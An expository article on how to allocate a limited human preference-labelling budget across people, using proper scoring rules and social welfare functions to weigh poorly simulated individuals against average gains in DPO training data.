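# Deciding whose preference labels to collect: social welfare objectives for a limited human-feedback budget

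## The problem of dividing a labelling budget between people

Developers of language models ask people which of two responses they prefer, then train the model on the answers. Human answers cost money, so developers often buy only some of them and use a model to predict the rest. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others, so choosing whom to ask is a matter of fairness as well as cost. Developers can choose using a social welfare function, a tool from welfare economics that scores each way of spending the budget by how well it represents each person.

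### Comparisons, labels and simulated labels

In a comparison, one person sees a prompt with two candidate responses, and the label records which response they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The person preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one.

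The older way of using labels has two stages. Developers fit a reward model, which learns to give preferred responses higher scores, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs only one stage. It starts with two copies of the language model and freezes one of them. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, DPO reads a preference probability off the two copies:

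$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the copy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The probability exceeds one half if training has raised the likelihood of $y_1$ by a larger factor than that of $y_2$. Training moves this probability towards the label, which is 1 if the person preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. DPO can also train towards a fractional target, such as 0.7.

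Most of the labels a developer would like to have do not exist. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five of 1,761 prompt-response pairs. If everyone had rated every pair, the study would have collected about 1.9 million ratings. It collected 5,475, under 0.3 per cent of that number.

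A simulated label fills one of these gaps. It is a model's predicted probability that the person would prefer a given response, based on a persona, a written profile that represents that person. For example, *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) presents a tool that rewrites fact-checking explanations for different readers. The paper uses models conditioned on reader profiles to simulate the readers' preferences, which avoids large-scale collection from people.

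### The budget

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest formulation of this choice. There are $N$ people and $M$ prompts, which give $N \times M$ comparisons. The base model has already simulated a label for each comparison. With a budget of $B$, the developer can replace $B$ of these with labels from the people themselves. The developer then trains the same base model on the combined data with DPO.

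With 500 people and 40 prompts, for example, there are 20,000 possible comparisons, and a budget of 20 per cent covers 4,000 of them. That averages eight labels per person, but one person could supply forty and another none. The developer also has to choose the whole batch before seeing any of its labels.

The work is an October 2026 preprint with no known peer-reviewed version or independent replication. Its experiments on trained models use personas with synthetic preferences, so they don't measure any real person's satisfaction. Its assumptions about simulators and human disagreement are easier to check, because other researchers have measured both.

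Earlier selection methods mostly look for the labels that most improve learning overall, without considering who gains. Suppose we score how accurately the training data represent two people on a scale from 0 to 1, with Ana at 0.85 and Ben at 0.70, and one more label would add 0.05 to the score of whoever supplies it. The average rises from 0.775 to 0.80 either way, but a label from Ana leaves the scores at 0.90 and 0.70, while a label from Ben leaves them at 0.85 and 0.75. A developer who cares about this difference needs a rule other than maximizing the average.

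### Who is harder to simulate

This matters only if simulators predict some people's preferences less accurately than others', as they seem to in Ding and colleagues' data. Before any purchase, the simulated labels score between 81 and 82 per cent on average in the four main collections of personas (Africa, Asia, North America and Europe), where 100 per cent would mean no error. The worst-off tenth of personas score 77 to 78 per cent. Some of that gap comes from selecting personas by their scores, because the bottom tenth of any noisy set of scores will be below the average even if everyone is equally predictable. Groups that researchers define in advance make a better test.

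Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, ran such a test on 23 open-weight models. They used 43,402 judgements by 971 annotators, who had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments or the politeness of work emails on a five-point scale. For each text, they compared the model's probability distribution over the five ratings with the distribution of ratings in a demographic group. Their similarity score is 1 when the two distributions match exactly, and it falls as more probability must be moved, or moved farther, to turn one into the other.

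With no demographic information in the prompt, most models came closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving more than a third of the probability by one step on the scale. Every model was also closest to college-educated annotators, while gender made almost no difference.

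Telling instruction-tuned models whom they were simulating backfired. When Occhipinti and colleagues added a demographic profile, the models' predictions moved towards the real answers of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness. Larger models showed this effect too. This is a concern for Ding and colleagues' simulated labels, which come from a small instruction-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) that reads a persona. The finding does not carry over exactly, because Occhipinti and colleagues studied ratings of single texts and their profiles held only one or two demographic facts, while a persona can hold much more.

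Knowing more about a person may not make predictions of their answers much more accurate. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulators of individual Americans from each person's answers to over 500 questions. They asked 1,784 of these people and their simulators new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Simulators given the full profile scored 0.748 for accuracy, compared with 0.746 for those given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for those given no profile, and 0.629 for random answers. Those with the full profile were better at telling people apart, but the correlation between their answers and the real ones still averaged only about 0.20.

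Simulation was more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but the education result agrees with what Occhipinti and colleagues found using different models and a different task.

A developer's usual checks may not reveal any of this. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned, talked to four models without knowing which was which, and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated each participant from a profile that included demographics, self-described values and a statement of how AI should behave. Across the whole population, the simulation's estimates of the four models' strengths correlated at 0.98 or better with those from the human rankings. But it predicted individual preferences poorly. When shown a participant's own conversations, GPT-4o picked that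 participant's favourite model 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a blind guess. When it had to hold the conversations itself, the figure fell to 32.3 per cent.

The participants' own ratings and rankings named the same favourite only 68.8 per cent of the time. That is a more reasonable ceiling for GPT-4o than 100 per cent, but it was far below even that. Some of its errors came from the order in which the models were listed, not from anything about the person. In the conversations it held itself, it ranked the first-listed model best in 44.9 per cent of trials and the last-listed in 7.2 per cent. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues call their prompting relatively naive, so better simulators may well do better.

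Newer models still predict some groups better than others. *PrivacySIM* (2026) reports how well models predict people's privacy behaviour, averaged over four models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without a profile, the models predicted something like an average user's behaviour, and they did worst on people with strong stances on privacy, who behave more restrictively than average. With a profile, they did worst on people the study classes as highly exposed. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) found that OpenAI's models were less accurate when a user's preference went against the stereotype. Which people are simulated badly therefore depends partly on the model and on what the profile contains, and a fixed list of disadvantaged demographic groups would miss some of them.

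### Disagreement that is more than noise

Unequal simulation would do little harm if people wanted much the same things and their labels differed only through carelessness. A developer could then use anyone's labels for everyone. The ratings that Ali and colleagues collected are evidence against this. Participants scored each response on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, and gave 27,375 ratings. In 85.3 per cent of cases, people who saw the same response gave it different scores. This is the study's most striking number but not the best evidence, because it counts any difference on a five-point scale, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering that the researchers chose for its potentially problematic output.

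Participants' disagreements lined up with gender, politics and ethnicity, which careless clicking would not produce. Men rated responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

People within each of these groups also disagree with one another. Within-group agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of that disagreement is surely noise, and some is people in the same group wanting different things. This is a reason to track results for each person, as Ding and colleagues do, since a group's average can look fine while many of its members are badly represented.

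Annotators of preference datasets also disagree. *Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed on over 30 per cent of the examples, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

PRISM-X provides evidence on the other side. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everybody's pooled preferences and another that also learned a separate adjustment for each person. Participants chose the individually adjusted model's opening response in 31.8 per cent of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5 per cent. After full conversations, the adjusted model led by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. If tastes clashed badly, one would expect a larger gap. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share a good deal of preference structure, but note that returning participants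 may have raised the same topics as two years before, in which case the pooled model could already have learned their individual tastes. Either way, the raw rate of disagreement probably overstates what a person loses when the training data represent them poorly.

### Two priorities that can conflict

A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number, which the decision-maker tries to maximize. Ding and colleagues define a person's utility by how accurately the training labels represent that person, so the function determines how much a gain in accuracy for one person counts compared with a gain for another.

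Ding and colleagues want the function to express two priorities. The first is for people whom the labels currently represent badly. It shifts as the developer spends the budget, because each useful label leaves a person better represented and weakens their claim on the next one. The second is for a group that the developer chooses because of the application's purpose, and it stays fixed however well the labels already represent that group. Their example is an educational assistant for guided practice, whose developer might put extra weight on users who prefer Socratic guidance to brief answers.

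Those users may be easy to simulate. A label from one of them then serves the purpose of the application but doesn't help the people whom the simulator gets most wrong. Something similar happens in the experiments, where the priority group is a random tenth of the personas. In the Asian collection, that group started at 82.31 per cent, above the overall average of 81.25 and almost five points above the worst-off tenth. Welfare economics doesn't fix how much weight each group's claim should get, so the developer has to choose.

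## Measuring how accurately the training labels represent each person

The utility that Ding and colleagues assign to each person, which they call supervision utility, starts from a perfect score of 1 and subtracts the average error in that person's training labels. Person $i$ has $M$ comparisons, one for each prompt. If the developer buys labels for a set of comparisons $S$, the person's utility is

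$$U_i(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j:(i,j)\notin S} \mathbb{E}\left(\hat p_{ij} - Y_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat p_{ij}$ is the simulated label for the first response to prompt $j$, and $Y_{ij}$ is the person's actual label, 1 if they prefer that response and 0 if not. The Brier loss is the squared difference between these labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the answers the person might give. The sum leaves out comparisons with a bought label, so they count as zero loss.

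Suppose a person has four comparisons and is certain to prefer the first response in each. The simulated labels are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, with losses of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49. The average loss is 0.175, so the utility is 0.825. Buying the fourth label would raise the utility to 0.9475, while buying the first would raise it only to 0.8275.

A model with no information about anyone can score 0.75 for everyone by setting every simulated label to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 whatever the person chooses. Before any purchase, the average score in Ding and colleagues' main collections is only 0.06 or 0.07 above that baseline, and the worst-off tenth of personas start only 0.02 or 0.03 above it.

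### What accuracy alone would miss

A simpler measure would be the share of comparisons in which the model favours the response that the person prefers. But DPO trains towards the simulated probability itself, so a label of 0.51 has a very different effect from one of 0.99. Take someone who would choose the first response 70 per cent of the time. Three different simulated labels would score as follows, on average:

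| Simulated label | Accuracy | Absolute error | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 70% | 0.496 | 0.246 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.420 | 0.210 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 0.304 | 0.294 |

Only the Brier loss is lowest for the true probability. Accuracy is the same for all three labels, and absolute error is lowest for the most exaggerated one.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. In the standard treatment, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005 technical report; journal version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery class the Brier score as strictly proper and accuracy as merely proper, because under accuracy other forecasts can tie with the true probability, though none can beat it. They also warn against the linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Despite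 its intuitive appeal, it encourages exaggeration in the same way as absolute error.

Overconfidence seems to be a problem in one of Ding and colleagues' datasets, OpinionQA, which holds Americans' survey answers. The experiments used 30 of its questions, each with three to five options. With the Brier loss extended to several options, a model that gave every option the same probability would score between 60 and 67 per cent, but the base model averaged only 42 to 44 per cent. A model that put all its probability on one option and was right 43 per cent of the time would score about the same, even though its accuracy would be better than chance.

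The Brier loss and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper, and forecasting tournaments use both, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The choice between them can change who counts as worse off. Suppose one person's simulated labels are all 0.5, while for another person the model is always 99 per cent sure but is wrong one time in five. The first person has the higher Brier loss (0.25 against 0.20), but the second has the higher logarithmic loss (0.93 against 0.69), because the logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Ding and colleagues describe the Brier loss as an implementation choice. It has the practical advantage of never exceeding 1, which keeps every utility between 0 and 1.

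### Model error and unpredictability

Write $p^*$ for the true probability that the person prefers the first response. The expected Brier loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat p - Y)^2 = (\hat p - p^*)^2 + p^*(1-p^*)$$

The first part is the model's error. The second is the person's own unpredictability, which no model can reduce. It ranges from zero for someone who always makes the same choice to 0.25 for someone who chooses at random.

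Under this measure, someone the model describes perfectly can count as worse off than someone it describes wrongly. Carla chooses at random, and the model correctly predicts 0.5 for all her comparisons, so her loss is 0.25 and her utility is 0.75. David always prefers the first response, but the model predicts only 0.6, so his loss is 0.16 and his utility is 0.84. The developer would also buy Carla's label next, because it removes a loss of 0.25 and David's removes 0.16. If each has 40 comparisons and all gains count equally, the developer would buy all of Carla's labels before any of David's.

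Carla's labels may not improve the data. Each one replaces 0.5, which exactly matched her tendencies, with a random 0 or 1. David's labels replace 0.6 with 1, which exactly matches his. On average, a single bought label is closer to $p^*$ than the simulated one only if the model's error is larger than the person's unpredictability. Over many comparisons, the randomness in Carla's labels should roughly average out in training, so their main cost is probably the money that could have been spent on David's.

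Ding and colleagues discuss a case just like Carla's. They answer that a label still settles that fixed comparison, since the developer now knows which response she chose. This answer is fair if the goal is to record the choices in the pool accurately, but weaker if the goal is a model that serves people well on new prompts, because the result of one coin toss doesn't help predict the next.

Real people are neither Carla nor David, but they aren't perfectly consistent. In PRISM-X, participants' ratings didn't always match their own rankings. If some people are more erratic than others, a developer using supervision utility will tend to collect extra labels from the more erratic people.

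### Counting only avoidable error

A developer could instead count only the model's error, $(\hat p - p^*)^2$. Carla's utility would then be 1, David's would stay at 0.84, and the developer would collect the next label from David.

The same problem arises with distributionally robust optimization, a standard training method that picks the model with the lowest loss on its worst group. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. One source always produces the number 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate for both sources, and its loss is the squared error.

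| Estimate | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the random source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The estimate 0.6 has a lower worst loss than 0.3, at 0.26 compared with 0.29. But its loss is only 0.03 lower than that of 0.3 on the random source, and 0.21 higher on the constant one. Agarwal and Zhang therefore subtract from each loss the lowest loss that any available estimate achieves on that source. They call the remainder regret and pick the estimate whose largest regret is smallest. Here they pick 0.3, because its largest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

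*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) reports the same thing happening in training. The experiment had two groups of 450 examples each and a minority group of 100. The researchers flipped a random 20 per cent of the labels in one of the large groups. The model couldn't learn the flipped labels, so that group's loss stayed the highest. The worst-group method ended up training on that group alone and gave no weight to the minority group, whose labels were clean.

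Minimax regret can also fail. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two groups, and another has losses of about 0.51 and 0.40. Most people would pick the second model. Minimax regret picks the first because it compares each model with the lowest loss any model achieves on each group, and a third model has zero loss on the first group, even though it is useless on the second.

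In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to hospital patients. Patients take different combinations of tests, and some combinations reveal less about the outcome than others. They compare each group's loss with an estimate of the best loss achievable from that group's tests. To get the estimate, they repeatedly train models on part of the group's data and test them on the rest. They then lower it by a margin for uncertainty, because too high an estimate would hide errors that a better model could avoid.

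Konti and colleagues point out that subtracting the achievable loss makes no difference if the goal is a low average, because it only shifts the total by a constant. But buying a label removes the whole loss on that comparison, including the part due to unpredictability. Scores with and without the subtraction can therefore rank purchases differently, even when all gains count equally.

Their estimates also rely on many patients per group. A developer who gets one answer per comparison can't tell a person's inconsistency from a model's mistake. Asking the same question again would help, but each repeat would use up another label. Ding and colleagues estimate $p^*$ from the predictions of other models, which can mislead when someone has settled tastes but a profile that reveals little about them. The other models would predict near 0.5, and a developer who counted only avoidable error would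 conclude, as with Carla, that there was nothing to fix. Yet this person needs human labels more than most, because no simulator can work out their preferences from the profile. The weak predictions that Peng and colleagues got even from very detailed profiles suggest that such people are common. This seems a better argument for keeping the full score than the one about settling a fixed comparison.

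Ding and colleagues tested both versions with a budget of 20 per cent. Average utility differed by at most 0.07 percentage points, and the utility of the worst-off tenth by at most about 0.1. The difference was clearest when they gave double weight to a priority group and extra weight to poorly represented people. The full score then left the priority group 0.7 to 1.0 points better off. All these figures are measured with the full Brier loss, which favours the full score, so a near tie is a good result for the alternative. But each comparison in the data has a single synthetic label, so the test can't show how the two versions would compare when people vary in how predictable they are.

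### What the measure leaves out

Supervision utility describes the training data, not how satisfied anyone is with the trained model's answers. Every label could correctly record a person's preference even if that person dislikes both responses in every comparison.

All of a person's comparisons also count equally. A mistake about which medical advice someone wants has the same effect on their utility as a mistake about which joke they prefer. Within a comparison, the loss is the same whichever response the model wrongly favours, even if one is much more harmful. Gneiting and Raftery mention proposals for asymmetric scoring rules, which can still be strictly proper, but someone would have to decide which mistakes are worse.

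Labels also don't record how strongly a person holds a preference. This makes Carla's case more troubling. People may choose at random because they don't care about the answer, so the people asked for the most labels could be the ones with the least to gain from them.

Finally, supervision utility assigns zero loss to a bought label even when it's wrong. Suppose a person truly prefers the first response but misclicks 10 per cent of the time, and the simulated label is 0.9. Measured against the true preference, the simulated label has a squared error of 0.01, while a bought label has an expected squared error of 0.10. Yet supervision utility counts buying the label as removing a loss of 0.09. When simulated labels are already good, careless human labels can therefore make the data worse while every reported score improves.

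### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Adding up utilities assumes that a gain of 0.05 means the same thing for everyone. Giving extra weight to the badly off also assumes that a person at 0.75 is worse off than a person at 0.84. Economists have long argued about whether such comparisons make sense for happiness or satisfaction. Ding and colleagues avoid much of that argument by measuring accuracy, which has the same definition for everyone. But the same problem arises if the developer treats accuracy as a benefit, since accurate labels may matter much more to one person than to another.

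Comparing scores between people also poses a statistical problem. Gneiting and Raftery warn that forecasting scores are directly comparable only if they refer to the same set of situations. Otherwise the scores reflect both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the situations were, as when one forecaster covers a place with steady weather and another a place where it changes daily. In Ding and colleagues' set-up, everyone gets the same prompts, but the preferences to be predicted differ between people, and the candidate responses can too.

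Meteorologists often adjust for this with a skill score, which divides the forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast by the largest possible improvement. With a constant prediction of 0.5 as the reference, Carla's skill score would be 0 and David's would be 0.36. Carla still comes last, because the largest possible improvement is that of a forecast that predicts every outcome correctly with certainty. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the problem fades as the number of forecasts grows. A developer who wants to compare people fairly therefore has to decide whether being hard to predict is itself a disadvantage that deserves more labels, because rescaling the scores doesn't settle that question.

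### Mean, Tail and Target

After a method has chosen its comparisons, Ding and colleagues calculate each person's utility from the actual labels in the dataset. They then summarize each allocation with three averages.

- **Mean** is the average utility over everyone.
- **Tail** is the average over the 10 per cent of people with the lowest utility.
- **Target** is the average over the designated priority group.

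When 10 per cent isn't a whole number of people, the person on the boundary gets a fractional weight. The African collection has 77 personas, so Tail is the sum of the seven lowest utilities and 0.7 of the eighth, divided by 7.7. Ding and colleagues use the same three averages for the trained model's predictions on new comparisons.

Target always refers to the same people within a dataset, but Ding and colleagues rank everyone again after each allocation, so two methods can have different people in their Tails. Tail can therefore change little even when someone who was at the bottom gains a lot. Suppose there are ten people, with the lowest two at 0.70 and 0.72 and the rest above 0.80. If the developer's labels raise the lowest person to 0.80, that person gains 0.10, but Tail rises by only 0.02 because the person at 0.72 is now the lowest.

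Tail can fall even when the people who started at the bottom gain. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues defined the priority group as the tenth of personas with the lowest estimated utility before any labels were bought. They compared equal weights with a setting that doubled this group's weight and also favoured poorly represented people in general. The second setting raised the group's utility by 3.3 to 3.8 points more than equal weights did, but Tail was 0.2 to 0.6 points lower. The extra labels for the group left fewer for everyone else, and some of those people fell into the new bottom tenth.

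## Giving more weight to people who are poorly represented

Once every person has a supervision utility, the developer needs a rule for deciding which set of utilities is best. Ding and colleagues score each possible set of bought labels $S$ with a social welfare function:

$$J(S)=\sum_i w_i\,h\big(U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big),\qquad h(u)=\begin{cases}u^{\rho}/\rho & \rho\neq 0\\ \log u & \rho=0\end{cases}$$

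The developer looks for the highest-scoring set that the budget allows. Each person has a positive weight $w_i$. The weights add up to 1 and are equal unless the developer gives some group priority. The curvature $\rho$ can be any number up to 1, including negative numbers, and sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone with a low utility. The shift $\varepsilon$ is a positive constant added to every utility, which Ding and colleagues mostly set to 0.5.

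Whatever the curvature, $h$ rises as utility rises. The score therefore never improves just because a well-represented person's labels get worse.

Voting theorists use the term "social welfare function" differently. In *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, it means a rule that turns people's rankings of some alternatives into one overall ranking. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no such rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more alternatives. The theorem doesn't rule out Ding and colleagues' function, which starts from numbers that they treat as comparable between people and so uses more information than rankings contain.

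### From the average to the minimum

Ana and Ben again have equal weights, with utilities of 0.85 and 0.70. This time, a label from Ana would raise her utility by 0.06, and a label from Ben would raise his by 0.05.

At $\rho=1$, $J$ is the average utility plus a constant. Ana's gain is larger, so the developer buys her label.

At $\rho=0$, $J$ is an average of logarithms, so maximizing it is the same as maximizing the product of the shifted utilities. Economists call the product without a shift Nash welfare. It is 0.6370 if Ana supplies the label and 0.6375 if Ben does, so Ben is the better choice. With a shift of 0.5, the products are 1.6920 and 1.6875, so Ana is the better choice. Ding and colleagues' function at $\rho=0$ therefore favours the worse-off person less than the usual Nash welfare does.

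As $\rho$ approaches minus infinity, only the lowest utility matters, so any gain for Ben outweighs any gain for Ana. The table shows how much Ana's label would have to add to match a gain of 0.05 for Ben, with a shift of 0.5.

| Curvature ($\rho$) | Gain for Ana that matches 0.05 for Ben |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 0.056 |
| −1 | 0.064 |
| −5 | 0.114 |
| −7 or lower | No gain is enough |

The result in the last row is due to the ceiling on utility. Ana can gain at most 0.15, and at $\rho=-7$ even that counts for less than Ben's gain of 0.05.

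### Where the function comes from

Economists once treated social welfare as the sum of everyone's happiness. Many later gave this up because they doubted that anyone could measure happiness or compare it between people. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) begins with Abram Bergson's replacement, a social welfare function whose form each of us chooses according to our own ethical or political values. Harsanyi argued that we have much less freedom in choosing that form.

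d’Aspremont and Mongin (2018) set out his aggregation theorem. Suppose that every individual, and also a moral observer, chooses between risky prospects in the way that expected utility theory requires. Suppose too that the observer is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. The weights needn't be equal, as the forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out.

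This is the case of $\rho=1$, with any weights, in Ding and colleagues' function. Lower values of $\rho$ conflict with the theorem if we treat supervision utility as something whose expected value people want to maximize. Suppose a developer can either give everyone a utility of 0.80 or toss a single coin that gives everyone 0.70 or 0.90. People who care only about their expected utility are indifferent, so the observer should be too. But a developer with $\rho$ below 1 prefers the certain 0.80.

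The conflict disappears if supervision utility isn't the right measure of how much people benefit. It measures how accurate a set of labels is, and each gain in accuracy may benefit a person less than the last. In that case, $h$ could convert accuracy into benefit, and the developer would still be adding up benefits, as Harsanyi recommends.

Economists have had a similar dispute over the theorem itself. Amartya Sen objected that utilities derived from choices under risk need not measure well-being, so a weighted sum of them need not be utilitarian. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) start their reply with an observer who ranks riskless options by the sum of individual utilities. They show that if this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets the theorem's conditions, any observer who meets those conditions must use a weighted version of the same sum. This doesn't settle the matter for labels,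 because someone would still have to show that accuracy is the utility to sum.

The curved versions draw more on research on income. Atkinson (1970), *On the measurement of inequality*, asked what equal income for everyone would produce as much social welfare as the actual distribution. The further this figure falls below the average income, the worse the inequality. The figure depends on a parameter for aversion to inequality, and Atkinson found that country rankings were highly sensitive to it. Aaberge (2017), a memorial article on his work, credits the paper with radically changing how economists measure inequality and notes that Kolm had independently put forward similar ideas.

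We can interpret $\rho$ by asking Atkinson's question. Ana and Ben's average utility is 0.775. At $\rho=-5$ with a shift of 0.5, a developer would be just as satisfied if both had 0.762, so the developer would accept a loss of up to 0.013 in average utility to close the gap between them.

The same family of functions appears in computer networking. Mo and Walrand (2000) use it in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control* to share a data network fairly among connections without help from its routers. They write the parameter as $\alpha = 1-\rho$ and also allow each connection its own weight. When several connections share a single link, every increasing, strictly concave function gives them equal shares. The choice of function matters once some connections use more of the network than others.

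In Mo and Walrand's example, one long connection crosses two links, and two short connections cross one link each. If each link can carry one unit, every unit given to the long connection displaces a unit of short-connection traffic on both links. Maximizing the total gives the long connection nothing and the short ones a full unit each. At $\rho=0$ the long connection gets a third of a unit and the short ones get two thirds each. At $\rho=-5$ it gets 0.47 and they get 0.53 each. In the limit all three get a half, and the total has fallen from 2 units to 1.5. Mo and Walrand note that equal rates are open to dispute, because the long connection then uses more of the network than either short one. The same difficulty arises when someone's preferences take many labels to represent accurately.

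### How a person's claim weakens as labels arrive

The extra weight on a gain comes from the slope of $h$. For every curvature, including 0, the slope at $u$ is $u^{\rho-1}$. A small gain in person $i$'s utility therefore raises $J$ by the size of the gain multiplied by

$$w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

When $\rho=1$, the exponent is zero, so all gains count equally apart from the fixed weights. When $\rho<1$, the exponent is negative, so the multiplier shrinks as utility rises.

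Suppose two people with equal weights have utilities of 0.77 and 0.87, the curvature is −5 and the shift is 0.5. A gain for the worse-off person counts $(1.37/1.27)^6 \approx 1.58$ times as much as an equal gain for the better-off person. The developer would still buy a label from the better-off person if it removed twice as much error as one from the worse-off person.

This advantage shrinks gradually as labels are collected. Each persona in Ding and colleagues' African collection has 612 comparisons. If every label from the person at 0.77 removed a loss of 0.5, each would raise their utility by about 0.0008. After about 122 labels, they would also be at 0.87 and would no longer get extra weight. A budget of 20 per cent covers about that many labels per person in this collection.

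The shift also affects the result. Ding and colleagues need it because $h$ has no finite value at a utility of zero when $\rho$ is zero or negative. With the same curvature of −5, the worse-off person's gain counts 1.92 times as much at a shift of 0.1 but only 1.39 times as much at a shift of 1. A developer using a shift of 1 would have to lower the curvature to about −7.3 to get back to 1.58. As Ding and colleagues acknowledge, choosing the shift is therefore partly a choice about how much priority the badly off should get. A value of $\rho$ means little unless the shift is reported with it.

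The effect of a curvature of −5 depends on how far apart people's utilities are. Before any purchase in the Asian collection, the average utility is about 0.81 and the worst-off tenth average about 0.77, so a gain at the lower level counts only about 1.2 times as much as the same gain at the average. In the Midwest part of OpinionQA, where the figures are 0.43 and 0.24, it counts about 3.9 times as much. This helps explain why changing the curvature alone moved Tail so little in the persona experiments.

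### When only the worst-off person counts

Ding and colleagues prove that a sufficiently negative curvature yields the max-min allocation, which makes the lowest utility as high as possible. This holds for any positive weights, so even a large fixed priority for some group no longer affects the allocation.

The proof is short. When $\rho$ is negative, maximizing $J$ means minimizing the weighted sum of $(U_i+\varepsilon)^\rho$. We can treat each of these terms as a penalty that grows as utility falls. Let $m^*$ be the lowest utility under the max-min allocation, and let $m_2$ be the best minimum that any other allocation achieves. Under the max-min allocation everyone has at least $m^*$, so the total penalty is at most $(m^*+\varepsilon)^\rho$. Every other allocation leaves someone at $m_2$ or lower. Even if that person has the smallest weight, $w_{\min}$, the total penalty is at least $w_{\min}(m_2+\varepsilon)^\rho$.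 The max-min allocation must win once the first number is smaller than the second, which happens when

$$\rho<-\frac{\log(1/w_{\min})}{\log\big((m^*+\varepsilon)/(m_2+\varepsilon)\big)}$$

If the smallest weight is 1/100, the two minimums are 0.80 and 0.79, and the shift is 0.5, a curvature below about −596 guarantees that the max-min allocation wins. It may also win at curvatures much closer to zero. For example, Ben's label beat any possible gain for Ana at −7. Still, the threshold is far below −5, the lowest curvature that Ding and colleagues tried.

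The assumed gap of 0.01 between the two minimums is also too large. With 612 comparisons per person, moving one label from one comparison to another lowers nobody's utility by more than 1/612, or about 0.0016, so the second-best minimum is at most that far below the best. For a best minimum of 0.80, the threshold then drops to about −3,700 or lower. A developer who wanted the max-min allocation would do better to maximize the minimum directly.

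The theorem also assumes that exactly one allocation achieves the best minimum, which is unlikely for a real pool. Suppose Dana's utility is slightly above the lowest person's, and the developer has bought some of her labels. The developer could replace one of those labels with one for another of her comparisons that has almost the same loss. Dana's utility would barely change and the lowest person's wouldn't change, so both allocations would have the same minimum. With hundreds of comparisons per person, such swaps will almost always exist.

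Much of the result still holds without this assumption. With $m_2$ defined as the highest minimum below $m^*$ that any allocation achieves, the same argument shows that the chosen allocation always achieves $m^*$ when the curvature is sufficiently negative. But the choice among allocations that tie at $m^*$ can now depend on the weights. For example, if either Ana or Ben has to end up lowest, the developer may choose the allocation that puts whichever of them has the smaller weight in that position.

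Mo and Walrand avoid this problem because their connections can receive any fraction of a link's capacity. Their definition of max-min fairness is also stricter, because it applies to connections above the minimum too. Raising one connection's rate must require lowering the rate of another that is no better off. Only one set of rates meets that condition.

### What a high welfare score guarantees

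For curvatures that are negative but not extreme, Ding and colleagues offer a different guarantee. With equal weights, a given welfare score implies a minimum for Tail, the average utility of the worst-off. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of people in the tail, then

$$\text{Tail}\;\geq\;\left[\frac{\rho J-(1-\alpha)(1+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\alpha}\right]^{1/\rho}-\varepsilon$$

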